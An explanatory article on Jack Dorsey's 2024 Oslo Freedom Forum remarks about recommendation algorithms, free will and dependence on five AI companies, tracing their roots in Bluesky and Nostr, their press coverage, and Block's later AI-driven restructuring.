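# Jack Dorsey's 2024 Oslo Freedom Forum remarks on algorithms, AI and free will

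## The Oslo conversation and its background

On 4 June 2024, Jack Dorsey, co-founder of Twitter and head of the payments company Block, told the Oslo Freedom Forum that the free speech debate was a distraction from a debate about free will, because the algorithms that select what people see online were programming them. He warned that everyone would come to depend in a similar way on AI tools from five companies. He called for a marketplace where users choose their own algorithms, and for open-source alternatives to the companies' AI.

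### The forum, the session and the date

The Oslo Freedom Forum is a yearly human rights conference. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York non-profit that works mainly against authoritarian governments, has held it since 2009. Thor Halvorssen, a Venezuelan film producer and activist, founded both. The sixteenth edition ran from 3 to 5 June 2024 under the theme "Reclaim Democracy". Most of the featured speakers listed in the Oslo Freedom Forum's *Re-Claim Democracy* (2024), such as the Cambodian opposition leader Sam Rainsy, have suffered for opposing a government.

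A technology executive fits the forum's programme because the foundation has a standing interest in software that governments cannot switch off. It devoted one of several parallel tracks on the forum's last day in 2024 to Bitcoin, and the 2026 programme adds social media protocols and open-source AI (Human Rights Foundation, *Announcing the Freedom Tech track at the 2026 Oslo Freedom Forum*, 2026). Dorsey had also taken part in the forum before. In *Disinformation, Bitcoin, and the Open Internet* (2020), he answered Halvorssen's questions about Twitter's part in public debate and about the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

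Lyn Alden, an independent financial analyst who wrote *Broken Money*, a history of currency, interviewed Dorsey in 2024. *The Power of Open Source* (Alden and Dorsey, 2024) was planned as a discussion of decentralized finance, social media and AI, where "decentralized" means that no single company or government runs the service. Alden's book treats modern money as a tool of electronic control, so she and Dorsey already shared a suspicion of central power, and nobody on stage had the job of arguing the other side.

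Press accounts disagree about the day Dorsey spoke. The Oslo Freedom Forum's *OFF 2024 Schedule* (2024) lists the session on day two, in a block from 11:55 to 13:30, just before the award of the Havel Prize for dissident artists. Day one was Monday 3 June, when the mayor of Oslo gave opening remarks, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *2024 Oslo Freedom Forum Photobook* (2024). Day two was therefore Tuesday 4 June, and the Spanish news agency EFE reported that day that Dorsey had spoken "este martes" (this Tuesday).

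The usual English source for the remarks, Hetzner's (2024) Fortune article *Twitter founder Jack Dorsey warns social media algorithms are draining people*, dates them to Wednesday, which is a day late. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the article as *Twitter founder Jack Dorsey warns social media is draining people* (2024) and changed "Wednesday" to "June 5". The forum had no main-stage programme that day. The Oslo Freedom Forum's *Financial Freedom Schedule* (2024), which covers the day's Bitcoin talks, lists Alden as speaking alone and has no slot for Dorsey. The confusion may have begun with an earlier Human Rights Foundation announcement that listed him among the speakers for the Bitcoin track.

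### Four terms

To follow much of what Dorsey said in Oslo, readers need to know the several meanings of "open" in software and roughly how a social media feed is put together.

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses and orders what a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. When someone finishes a YouTube video about baking bread, the site scores other videos by how likely this viewer is to click on them and keep watching, and puts those with the highest scores at the top. It then uses what the viewer does next in its next round of predictions. Two people who open the same site at the same moment therefore see different pages.

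An open protocol is a set of public technical rules that anyone may build on, so no single company controls the service. *Can Jack Dorsey Reinvent the Internet by Making Twitter More Like Email?* (Masnick, 2019) uses the familiar example of email to explain the idea. A Gmail customer can write to a colleague whose university runs its own mail server because both systems follow the same rules. Google can close the customer's Gmail account, but it cannot stop them from using email through another provider.

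Open source is a property of a program, whereas a protocol governs how programs communicate. Anyone may read, change and reuse the code of an open-source program, such as the Firefox web browser. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* (2025) defines closed-source software as proprietary software that comes with restrictions on its use. A closed-source program can still use an open protocol, as Microsoft's Outlook does when it sends mail.

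An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that turn a question into an answer, anyone can download and run. People often call such models "open source", although the developer may keep the training data and methods private. One example is R1, which the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025 as a rival to the leading American models. *Block launches open-source AI agent Goose* (Schwartz, 2025) reported that R1 cost far less to develop than those models. A student can run one of the smaller versions of R1 on a laptop with the internet switched off, so DeepSeek doesn't see the student's questions, but the student cannot rebuild the model from scratch using the download alone.

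### From Twitter to Bluesky

Dorsey had long been unhappy with how Twitter had developed when he spoke in Oslo. In December 2019, while he was still its chief executive, he wrote that Twitter had once been so open that many people expected it to become a common internet standard, like the email protocol. He said it had instead centralized "for a variety of reasons, all reasonable at the time". *Twitter's Bluesky* (2019) reproduces the thread. In August 2022, he told a user who asked that his biggest regret was that Twitter had become a company, a remark later quoted by Fortune (2023).

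The fullest account of what went wrong comes from an interview Dorsey gave less than four weeks before Oslo to Mike Solana, who runs the technology outlet Pirate Wires. In the interview, *The End of Social Media* (Solana, 2024), Dorsey called the choice of advertising Twitter's "core, critical sin". Twitter needed a business model to go public, and it copied Facebook's because that was working. But Twitter sold mostly brand advertising, in which a large company pays to be seen and can easily take its money elsewhere. Such companies cared about Google and Facebook and treated Twitter as an afterthought.

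Dorsey said a consumer-goods company such as Unilever might dislike something on Twitter and threaten to withdraw advertising worth perhaps a fifth of Twitter's revenue. If Twitter refused to act, its share price could fall by more than half and employees whose pay depended on the shares would leave, so Twitter would give in. His example was the suspension of Donald Trump's account in January 2021. He called it right for the business, because Twitter would otherwise probably have lost all its advertisers, but wrong for the world and the internet.

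Dorsey, a former chief executive, was explaining decisions that he had made or overseen, and he blamed a revenue model. Solana was also a friendly questioner, who introduced him as perhaps the most misunderstood leader in technology. But Dorsey had already acted on part of his complaint five years earlier, when he had something to lose.

On 11 December 2019, Dorsey announced that Twitter would fund an independent team of up to five people, called Bluesky, to find or create an open protocol for social media. Twitter would eventually become one of many clients for that protocol, much as Gmail is one way to use email. Twitter could not delete posts from a protocol it did not control, so pressing the company to do so would achieve little. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise concluded from the Solana interview that governments could keep making demands but companies would lack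 the technical means to comply.

The 2019 thread also contains an early version of the Oslo argument. Dorsey wrote that the value of social media was shifting from hosting and removing content to "recommendation algorithms directing one's attention". As Engadget reported in *Twitter will fund development of an open social media standard* (2019), he complained that these algorithms were typically proprietary and that users could not choose or build alternatives. He added that social media's incentives often drew attention to controversy and outrage.

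Reactions to the plan were mixed. The writer Mike Masnick, whose paper *Protocols, Not Platforms* Dorsey cited as an inspiration, had heard for years that no large company would volunteer for such a change. In Techdirt's *Twitter Makes A Bet On Protocols Over Platforms* (2019), he welcomed the plan as a cautious first step that could fail in many ways. The software developer Manton Reece doubted Twitter's motive. He pointed out that its business depended on having everyone's tweets in one place, and he suspected that the company mainly wanted somebody else to do the messy work of curation.

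### The break with Bluesky

Bluesky became a separate company in late 2021 under Jay Graber, a developer Dorsey had picked to lead it. Twitter provided the initial funding, which Fortune put at $13 million and Dorsey at $14 million. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Late that year the two companies ended their agreement, which also ended the plan for Twitter to run on Bluesky's protocol. Musk renamed Twitter X in 2023.

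Dorsey stayed on Bluesky's board until spring 2024. On 4 May a user on X asked whether he was still a member and he answered "no", as Engadget reported in *Jack Dorsey says (on X) that he's not on the Bluesky board* (2024). Bluesky confirmed his departure the next day in a note thanking him, which appears in We Distribute's *Jack Dorsey is No Longer on Bluesky's Board of Directors* (2024). He had also deleted his Bluesky account.

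He gave Solana two reasons. First, Bluesky had become an ordinary company, with venture capital, shares and a board, when he had wanted only a protocol. Second, people fleeing Musk's Twitter for Bluesky had asked Graber's team to provide moderation tools and remove certain users, and the team did both. He said Bluesky was "literally repeating all the mistakes we made".

Both complaints are hard to reconcile with Bluesky's early history. In *Announcing Bluesky PBLLC*, Graber (2022) introduced Bluesky as a company with Dorsey on its board, called moderation an important part of any online social forum, and promised to build tools for it. Dorsey answers that Graber chose the corporate form under pressure to survive, and that he had been uneasy about it since Musk's bid. That may be so, but he remained on the board for two more years.

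The technologist Ben Werdmuller raised a different objection in his response to the interview, *An Interview With Jack Dorsey*. He argued that Bluesky had banned people from its own app, not from the underlying protocol. Another company could build an app on the same protocol and show their posts, just as a person without a Gmail account can still send email. Werdmuller is right about the design, but it made little practical difference in 2024, when nearly everyone on the network used Bluesky's app.

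By then Dorsey had moved his support to Nostr, an open protocol for social media with no company behind it. The pseudonymous Brazilian programmer fiatjaf created it. A Nostr user holds a private cryptographic key, which signs each message, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The identity belongs to whoever holds the private key, so no company can take it away, and the user can carry it from one app to another. Dorsey thought that the signatures would also help against deepfakes, since readers could confirm that a message came from its supposed author. He admitted that he had no answer for fake videos that a third party makes and posts.

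He also conceded that Nostr was "weird and hard to use", but he liked that it had no chief executive for a government to summon and no advertisers to please. He thought Nostr met every aim of his 2019 thread and Masnick's paper, and that Bluesky did not. Masnick evidently disagrees, since he now sits on Bluesky's board.

### Policy and algorithm

Near the end of the interview, Dorsey criticized X's slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", which meant that the company would leave some offending posts up but show them to fewer people. He called this another tool of censorship. He told Solana that anyone who believes in free speech has to look at where decisions about it are now made, and that is "not the policy, it's the actual algorithm itself". Of his claims in the interview, this one leads most directly to his Oslo remarks.

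The likely reasoning is that a moderation policy affects only posts that break a rule, while a ranking system sorts every post, including the great majority that nobody objects to. Most users read only a small share of the posts available to them, so an author whose posts always rank low is allowed to speak but reaches almost no one, and will probably never find out why.

Dorsey's point about reach is sound, but he separated policy from algorithm too sharply. X's treatment of offending posts was itself a policy, which the algorithm carried out. People at the company decide what the software should promote or bury, even if they cannot foresee every result. Outright bans also still matter, as Dorsey must have thought when he counted them among his reasons for leaving Bluesky.

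In the same conversation he praised the algorithm that X was then using. He had unfollowed almost everyone; Gizmodo found that he still followed only a handful of accounts, including Musk's and Edward Snowden's. He kept seeing the same posts, and he thought the feed had improved because the software could infer more from his clicks than from his list of follows. He expected the follow button to disappear eventually. In Oslo he later described this ability to learn people's preferences from their behaviour as "super dangerous". The two positions are compatible only if he objects to who controls the algorithm and not to how well it predicts. His one request to X, that it let people choose their algorithm or write their own, suggests that this was his objection.

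Solana also asked whether looser rules on speech might tip that year's American election. Dorsey did not know, but he thought the rules mattered less than AI models and the people who would use them to manipulate voters. He called these a much bigger unknown.

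## What Dorsey argued

Dorsey had told Solana in May that the algorithm now makes the decisions that matter for free speech. In Oslo he discussed how the algorithm affects the people who use it. Hetzner gives the fullest English account of these remarks, but he paraphrases several important steps in the argument, and other outlets quote parts that he leaves out.

### From preferences to a marketplace

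Dorsey warned the audience that his claim would sound "a little bit crazy". He called the free speech debate "a complete distraction right now" and said the real debate should be about free will, because "we are being programmed".

Dorsey said that users tell the algorithm their preferences "implicitly and explicitly all the time", for instance by watching a video to the end or following an account. Recommendation algorithms, which he called "discovery mechanisms", then present content to them as interesting. When users engage with it, "the algorithm continues to build more and more of this bias". He said people can resist, but the algorithm "knows us better than we know us".

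After discussing bias, Dorsey argued that people have come to rely on the algorithm so much that it is changing "the agency we have", meaning their capacity to form and act on their own choices. Blaze Media's *Social media matrix destroys free will; Dorsey admits 'we are being programmed'* quotes more of the sentence, in which he corrects himself to "the free agency we have".

Musk had already tried one possible remedy, publishing the code, when Twitter released part of its recommendation algorithm in March 2023, according to It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (2026). Dorsey thought this did not solve the main problem. UnHerd (2024) quotes him calling the algorithm "effectively a black box", a system whose output users cannot predict. Hetzner paraphrases a second reason, which is that the company can change the algorithm at any time, so what outsiders learn from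 the code may soon be wrong.

Dorsey's answer was to "give people choice and let people build their own algorithms". EFE also reports that he called for a real market in algorithms and saw no other solution. Shibu writes in *Jack Dorsey Says Social Media Has an Algorithm Problem* that Dorsey imagined some users would build an algorithm and lay it over an existing network, while others would take one from a party they trust and swap it when they liked. Hetzner describes users as choosing the black boxes they find most trustworthy.

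Dorsey's proposal keeps recommendation algorithms. He said that Google and Facebook were valuable because they solved the real problem of finding things on the internet. He objected to one company deciding how everyone does this, and said that "the public square cannot be owned by one company".

### How a small preference fills a feed

Dorsey gave no figures for the loop he described, but an invented example shows how it could work. Suppose a feed shows a user 1,000 posts per round, and the first round is split evenly between football and gardening. In every round, the user clicks on 12% of the football posts and 10% of the gardening posts. The algorithm then sets each topic's share of the next round to match its share of those clicks.

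In the first round, the user clicks on 60 football posts and 50 gardening posts, so football makes up 60/110, or about 55%, of the second round. The ratio of football to gardening grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, so after n rounds football's share is 1.2ⁿ/(1.2ⁿ + 1).

| Rounds completed | Football's share of the feed | Expected clicks per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 110 |
| 1 | 55% | 111 |
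| 5 | 71% | 114 |
| 10 | 86% | 117 |
| 20 | 97% | 119 |

The user likes football only slightly more than gardening, yet football fills about 86% of the feed after ten rounds. This gains the company only seven clicks per thousand posts, which it would lose if the user could keep the feed at half football and half gardening.

The loop is also slow to correct itself. If the user came to prefer gardening after the tenth round and the two click rates swapped, football would still fill most of the feed until the split became even again ten rounds later.

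None of this amounts to programming the user, because the user's own preferences stayed the same for the first ten rounds while the feed changed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) treats the user's interests as something that recommendations can change, and sets out mathematical conditions under which those interests run to an extreme. They often do so quickly when the recommender predicts the user perfectly, and more slowly when it keeps showing some random items and draws on a growing pool of items. But the model assumes that interests respond to recommendations, so only studies of real users can show whether feeds change them. The paper also notes that interests can't be observed directly.

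The football example also leaves out the measures against monotony that real feeds have. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the code X published in August 2026 includes such measures.

### Five companies

Dorsey said something similar was happening in AI. According to EFE, he said researchers had once shared their work openly, but the field had since become closed and concentrated in five companies. He said these companies "are building tools that we will all become entirely dependent upon", and that the tools are so complicated that "we have no idea how to verify the correctness".

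According to EFE, Dorsey also argued that if people waited months or years, they would be too dependent to act, so they needed an open-source alternative to the five companies. He did not say what would make the dependence permanent. Perhaps schools and offices would build their work around the tools until few people could manage without them, and rivals would lack the money to catch up. He also gave no date or threshold, so nobody can tell whether it is already too late.

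Dorsey did not name the companies. Hetzner guessed that he meant OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, Google's DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and perhaps Musk's xAI. If the guess is right, "closed" was too strong. Meta was already releasing the weights of its Llama models, and xAI had released those of Grok 1 in March 2024, but neither company had to release its next model.

Hetzner also wrote, in his own words rather than Dorsey's, that AI tools will influence people's thinking at a subconscious level, even if their algorithms are transparent. In the passages that the press quotes directly, Dorsey complains that people will depend on AI tools and cannot check them. That is a different worry, because an accountant may depend completely on a spreadsheet without it changing what she wants.

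A language model might influence its users more than a spreadsheet does. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn from people's preferences while the models' answers influence those preferences, which is closer to Dorsey's account of the feed. The paper also argues that fitting a model to each user would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. If so, having more AI models to choose from would not by itself break the loop.

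### Two proposals from 2019

The idea of a marketplace of algorithms predates Dorsey's 2024 remarks. In his 2019 thread about Bluesky, he pointed to Masnick's essay and an article by Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist who runs the software company Wolfram Research, as sources for it. Fox Business' *Twitter floats dramatic change to how social media platforms recommend content* reported that he shared Wolfram's article.

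Masnick's *Protocols, Not Platforms* proposed a "marketplace of filters" on top of open protocols. A user might take a filter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, run it in another developer's app, and adjust it to show more news about the European Union. Users could switch filters without losing their contacts, which would give providers a reason to treat them well. Masnick conceded that people might pick filters that matched their views, though he expected the effect to be limited. He also admitted that most users do not want to adjust many settings.

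Wolfram made his proposal to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 June 2019. In his written testimony, *Optimizing for Engagement* (Wolfram, 2019), he argued that even with a program's complete code, people often cannot work out what it will do without running it. He called this computational irreducibility. Because of it, nobody could prove, for instance, that a feed will never show a certain kind of harmful post. Wolfram therefore saw little use in auditing such systems from the inside, and suggested letting users decide whom to trust.

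Wolfram offered two ways to do this. In the first, the platform would still store the posts, sell the advertising and turn each post and user into a set of numerical features, but the user would choose an outside "final ranking provider" to order the posts. In the second, the platform would keep its own ranking, and a "constraint provider" would set rules for the results. His example was a rule that a user should see, on average, as many left-leaning items as right-leaning ones. The half-and-half rule for football and gardening is another such constraint.

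The two men disagreed about how much users would understand. Masnick wanted completely transparent rules, whereas Wolfram assumed the ranking would remain opaque and users would rely on reputation and results. Dorsey's remarks in Oslo are closer to Wolfram's view, since he also thought users could not predict a feed by reading its code.

### Free will and agency

Philosophers usually discuss free will together with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything a person does. Some think determinism would make free action impossible. Others think people act freely as long as they act on their own reasons and nobody forces them. Dorsey's argument does not depend on which view is right. If determinism rules out free will, people had none before Twitter either, and a choice of algorithms would not give them any. It could plausibly give them more agency, the word Dorsey went on to use.

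Dorsey suggests something stronger when he says that the algorithm knows people better than they know themselves, and when he uses the word "programmed". But a person can still choose something that others predicted, as when a waiter knows that a regular customer will order the soup. The word "programmed" doesn't fit well either, because a computer carries out every instruction in its program, while the user in the football example ignores almost nine posts in ten.

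Dorsey's argument is stronger if it is about which preferences a feed serves. Someone may click on celebrity gossip every evening but wish they read more about politics. A feed that learns from clicks will give them more gossip, because their clicks don't reflect that wish. A rule that reserves half the feed for politics would let them act on it. The click-based feed therefore reduces their agency, and the rule restores some of it. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of free will.

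It does not make free speech a distraction, though, because even a user who can choose any algorithm cannot find a post that a government has forced a company to delete.

### Open code and open AI

Dorsey's two views on openness are hard to reconcile. He thought a feed would remain a black box even if its code were published, yet he wanted open-source AI because the companies' tools were so complicated that nobody could verify them. But publishing a model does not make it simpler. Anyone who downloads a large language model receives billions of numbers, and Wolfram's argument about prediction applies to those numbers as much as to a feed.

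Dorsey could reply that openness is useful even if nobody can fully predict the system. Experts with their own copy can run it on millions of test questions or compare it with an earlier version without the developer's permission. Users can leave the developer by running the model themselves or moving to someone else who runs it. A company can change the algorithm behind a feed on its servers at any time, but it can't change a model that users have downloaded to their own machines.

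What experts can learn about an algorithm depends on how much the company publishes. X published new code for its main feed in January 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who called it a "redacted" version that nobody could use for an audit. The 2023 release had shown that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, but the new one left out such weights, the trained model and its training data. X had also begun using a neural network for more of the ranking, which Thickstun thought made the feed harder to understand, even for the company's own engineers.

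X published much more on 13 August 2026. According to Antipov, the release included the weights actually in use, the code that filters posts and a model called Phoenix, and the feed was no longer an almost complete black box. Outsiders could now see that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it. Dorsey was too quick to dismiss published code, because weights like these show users what the company has decided to reward, even though they don't show which post will come next.

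His point about sudden changes still applies. It's FOSS reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to publish all of X's code and let outside reviewers confirm that it matches what the company runs. Reviewers would have to repeat that check whenever X changed the code.

Expert tests of feeds and AI models can find faults but cannot show that there are none, so they fall short of the verification Dorsey asked for. Most people also cannot run these tests and would have to trust those who can.

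People need a good alternative before they can leave a company's AI model, and someone has to pay to train that alternative. If only large companies can afford to, the public gets an open model only when one of them releases it. Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would open its Grok 3 model in about six months, but nearly a year later it had not done so.

### Choosing among black boxes

People often make sensible choices between things they don't understand. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a similar point in *Sub-Re-Intermediation* (2021), a blog post about Wolfram's plan, when he joked that the plan had reinvented editors. Newspaper readers don't see editorial meetings, but they can compare two papers and cancel one. Similarly, users who can quickly switch feeds have some power over the people who make them, even if they can't see how any of the feeds work.

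Users could also check whether a feed follows certain rules without understanding how it ranks posts. For example, anyone can count the posts to see whether half are about gardening. Users would still need to agree on what counts as a gardening post, and in Wolfram's example of political balance, a machine learning system makes that kind of decision.

The marketplace of algorithms would work better if Dorsey's diagnosis is true only in a modest form, in which feeds amplify small preferences. A user could then notice that football has taken over the feed and pick another algorithm. But if feeds change what people want without their noticing, users will choose the next algorithm with preferences that the last one helped to form, and may well choose one that gives them more of the same. If Masnick is right about settings, many users will not choose at all, and whoever picks the default algorithm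 will keep most of the power.

Shalizi doubted that the market would work well even for users who do choose. Wolfram expected platforms to pay ranking providers a commission, presumably out of advertising revenue, so the providers would have the same reason to chase clicks as the platforms do. The platform could still remove any post, and it would still compute the features the providers had to use. Large providers would also tend to drive out small ones, because serving millions of people takes a great deal of computing power and an algorithm that learns from more users makes better predictions.

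An open protocol would deal with the platform's veto. Subscriptions might improve the incentives, although paid algorithms would have to compete with free ones. Neither would remove the advantages of size, so a marketplace of algorithms could have about as few sellers as Dorsey counted in AI.

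## Press coverage, reactions and Dorsey's later conduct

EFE reported on the talk the same day and led with Dorsey's defense of open-source AI as a counterweight to the large companies. His remarks about free speech and free will came further down. The next day Musk endorsed a video clip of those remarks on X, and most later English-language reports started from the clip.

### Five versions of one talk

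In Fortune, Hetzner reported Dorsey's warning about five companies and treated social media as the first case of a danger that AI would repeat. But he focused on Dorsey as a "remorseful" founder and compared him to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb. Dorsey had expressed regret about Twitter before, though he does not apologize in any of the Oslo remarks that Hetzner quotes.

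In Entrepreneur, Shibu put Musk's agreement in the headline, explained the marketplace of algorithms in some detail and left out the argument about AI companies. UnHerd, a British opinion site, called Dorsey the "21st century's Grigori Rasputin", after the bearded mystic at the last tsar's court. It gave one sentence to his idea that people should build their own algorithms, then asked whether anyone was good at coding. The joke is fair, since few users could build one, but Dorsey also wanted them to be able to choose algorithms made by others.

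Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, wrote that Dorsey had "come clean" and explained that "the entire thing is rigged", though "rigged" was the outlet's own word.

| Report | Led with | Warning about five AI companies | Call for open-source AI | Choice of algorithms | Musk's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFE | Open-source AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hetzner | A remorseful founder and lost free will | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
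| Shibu | Musk's agreement | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| UnHerd | Mockery of Dorsey | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blaze Media | An admission that social media is rigged | No | No | No | No |

Only EFE reported his call for an open-source alternative to the five companies, so readers of the other four reports saw at most one of his two proposals. People who saw only a post about the clip may have seen neither. The post that UnHerd embedded said that algorithms were programming and manipulating people and that Musk agreed, but it did not mention AI or any remedy.

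Listeners who heard Dorsey's warning without his proposed remedy could apply it to their own grievances. Jason Whitlock, who hosts a show for Blaze Media, took Dorsey to mean that the platforms had set out "to program a better America". He said this was why American attitudes to same-sex marriage had changed so fast. But the feed Dorsey described would show a user who disliked same-sex marriage more posts against it. Support had also been growing in American polls since the 1990s, before Twitter existed. Whitlock was closer to Dorsey's view when he said that a company that decides what to amplify can make a person's freedom to speak count for little. Dorsey had told Solana much the same in May.

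### Musk and the critics

Musk commented only, "Yeah, Jack is right". Hetzner pointed out that Dorsey had also warned against depending on any one chief executive, which covered Musk as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, and doubted that Musk meant to endorse that part. Musk is also unlikely to have meant to endorse everything else, since Dorsey had dismissed Musk's own remedy of publishing the code. Dorsey was not attacking X, however, and according to Shibu, he said its team was the only one at its level thinking about letting people choose their algorithm.

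Some X users questioned Dorsey's standing to make the argument, and one asked why he had not said this when he ran Twitter. He answered that he had, and that Twitter was the first platform to let people turn the algorithm off, by switching to a feed of the accounts they follow. He had indeed raised the subject in his 2019 thread. The off switch is weaker evidence because it gives users a choice of two feeds from the same company, and because Twitter had only begun ranking its main feed in 2016, a few months after Dorsey returned to run it.

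Another user suggested removing recommendation algorithms altogether, which goes further than Dorsey did.

Five weeks after Oslo, Marx (2024), in *Jack Dorsey's Embrace of Crypto-Libertarianism*, interviewed David Gerard, who wrote *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*, a book critical of cryptocurrency. They discussed Dorsey's exit from Bluesky, his "obsession with Bitcoin" and his "contributions (or lack thereof) to modern technology". Gerard's complaint was about Dorsey in general, and a thin technical record would not make Dorsey wrong about feeds.

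When Dorsey proposed his remedies, he had already backed one open protocol and then given up on the company building it. He asked for a market and for open software, but none of the five reports mentions him asking for a law, which could require platforms to allow outside algorithms. His politics may explain this gap in the proposal.

### The prediction about fakes

People sometimes attribute to the Oslo talk a warning Dorsey gave almost three weeks later. On 23 June 2024, at the Festival of the Sun, a music event in Tuscany, he said that within five to ten years people "will not know what is real and what is fake". According to Shibu's *Jack Dorsey Says It Will Soon Be 'Impossible to Tell'*, he blamed deepfakes and said it would feel like living in a simulation. Musk replied, "How do we know we aren't already there?" The two talks are easy to confuse because in Tuscany Dorsey repeated his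 point about free will and again called for open-source AI.

Dorsey advised people to trust nothing, including him, and to verify things through experience. That is little help to someone checking whether a video from a distant war is genuine. The signed messages he had praised in May would at least let them check who had posted it.

Dorsey also worried that people who leave mental tasks to their devices stop "building those connections" in their brains, according to Windows Central's *Jack Dorsey says we won't know what is real anymore*.

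### A motive for the programming

In Oslo, Dorsey said that "we are being programmed", which left open who was doing it and why. He was more specific at the Africa Bitcoin Conference in December 2024. Weedston's *They're programming you* quotes him as saying that people who post on social media are "doing work for that company for free", because every like is a signal to an algorithm. He said most of these algorithms serve only to increase impressions (the number of times content appears on a screen) and therefore advertising revenue. He also said he should not have to rely on Google's algorithm to tell him what deserves attention, "because they're programming you", and that Google could change it at any point.

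This motive fits his complaint to Solana about Twitter's advertising model, but it fits Whitlock's version badly because a company paid per ad impression has no obvious reason to care what its users believe as long as they keep looking.

A TikTok account with more than 400,000 followers reposted the clip in October 2025, and commenters repeated an old objection, with one asking, "Where was he with this in 2015?" By then Dorsey had been making the same case for years. He made it again in a 2025 podcast with Nicolai Tangen, head of NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. NBIM's *Block CEO* lists open protocols and algorithmic choice among its subjects.

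### Goose

In AI, Dorsey could act on his own advice through his company, Block. On 28 January 2025, Block released Goose, an open-source agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as checking code for bugs or sending emails. Dorsey had posted "Open source everything" on X the day before. Schwartz reported that users could connect Goose to different models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

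Goose passes a user's request to a language model, which generates the steps for Goose to carry out in the user's files and programs. Although Goose is open source, a user who connects it to o1 still relies on a closed model running on OpenAI's servers. A user who downloads R1 can use Goose without relying on the model's developer.

### Block rebuilds itself around AI

In February 2026, Block announced that it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. By then it had used Goose internally for about 18 months, according to *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more and do it better. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

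He described the decision in a podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*. He said that in December 2025 the models went from being good at prototypes to understanding large, old code bases like Block's. His team then took under three weeks to work out the smallest number of people who could keep the service running, satisfy the regulators, and meet the company's promises to investors while rebuilding it. They left some room for mistakes, and he admitted they had made some.

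Block works remotely, so nearly everything its staff do leaves a record, such as a message, a piece of code or a recorded meeting. Under the plan, an AI system would use these records to answer questions about the company, which managers used to do by passing information up and down. In an essay for Sequoia Capital, Dorsey and Roelof Botha, a Sequoia partner who sits on Block's board, called the result "a company built as an intelligence". Dorsey told the podcast that ideally all 6,000 employees would report to him.

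The models behind this come from other companies. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. Those versions only came out in February 2026, so the team must have tried earlier ones in December. Anthropic and OpenAI are both on Hetzner's list of the five companies Dorsey probably meant in Oslo.

Block acknowledges the dependence in its annual report for 2025, writing that its use of AI relies on "third-party large language models that we do not control" and that higher prices or limited access could hurt the business. Block already depends on these models, whereas many of the risks companies list in such reports are hypothetical.

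### Was it really AI?

Some critics doubt that AI explains the layoffs. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported suspicions that companies were attributing ordinary cost-cutting to AI. Kowitt (2026), in *Jack Dorsey's Mass Job Cuts Expose Tech's Bogus Narrative*, accepted that AI played a part but also blamed absentee leadership and overexpansion during the pandemic. Both articles were about Dorsey as a manager and did not respond to his Oslo remarks. Their doubts still matter here because if Block had too many employees, it depends on AI less than Dorsey suggests.

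Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired during the pandemic but said this left much unexplained. Amrita Ahuja, the company's finance chief, told Estrada to "look at the data". Gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019, reached $1 million in 2025 and would be about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

The last of these figures is weak evidence, because most of the jump to $2 million per employee comes from dividing by fewer people and would be the same whatever the reason for the layoffs. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18% in 2026, which would have meant about $1.2 million per employee with the same staff. Ahuja's better evidence comes from only one project, a risk model that had once taken a full quarter to build and now took a fraction of that time.

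### Dependence on five companies, or on one

Block argues in its defence that it can switch suppliers. In July, Block (2026) said it had signed an open letter supporting open-weight models because it wanted organisations to be able to run and adapt AI themselves "rather than ceding control to a single provider". It also pointed out that Goose works with any model. If Anthropic doubled its prices, for example, Block could move the work to OpenAI.

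This protects Block against any one company, but in Oslo Dorsey was worried about all five. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would leave Block as dependent on the group as before. Block has also drawn closer to both by founding the Agentic AI Foundation with them in December 2025 and contributing Goose to it. The layoffs made it harder for Block to reverse its reliance on AI, because replacing 4,000 people who knew how the company worked would take far longer than switching models. Dorsey had warned in Oslo that people who waited would become too dependent to act, and Block is now a fair example of how that could happen.

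Block could stop relying on closed models if an open-weight model could do the same work, and it says it is investing in open research on frontier models. It has also published other open tools, and its *Open Source* page features Buzz, a workspace for people and AI agents that runs on Nostr and that teams can host themselves. Block has been more careful with its own speech model, Dessa. When Dorsey announced it in October 2026, the company gave access only to a limited set of AI safety researchers and set no date for a public release, according to EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers*. Block may have good safety reasons for this, but the five companies could give the same reasons for keeping their models closed.

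### Prompting the customer

Block is also building an assistant that resembles the feeds Dorsey criticised. Moneybot, part of its payments service Cash App, offers customers financial guidance before they ask for it. Dorsey told the Sequoia podcast that money is "the most honest signal in the world", and that Block could use what it learns from transactions to "prompt our customers instead of waiting for them to prompt us". In Oslo he had called it "super dangerous" to rely on an algorithm that learns in this way.

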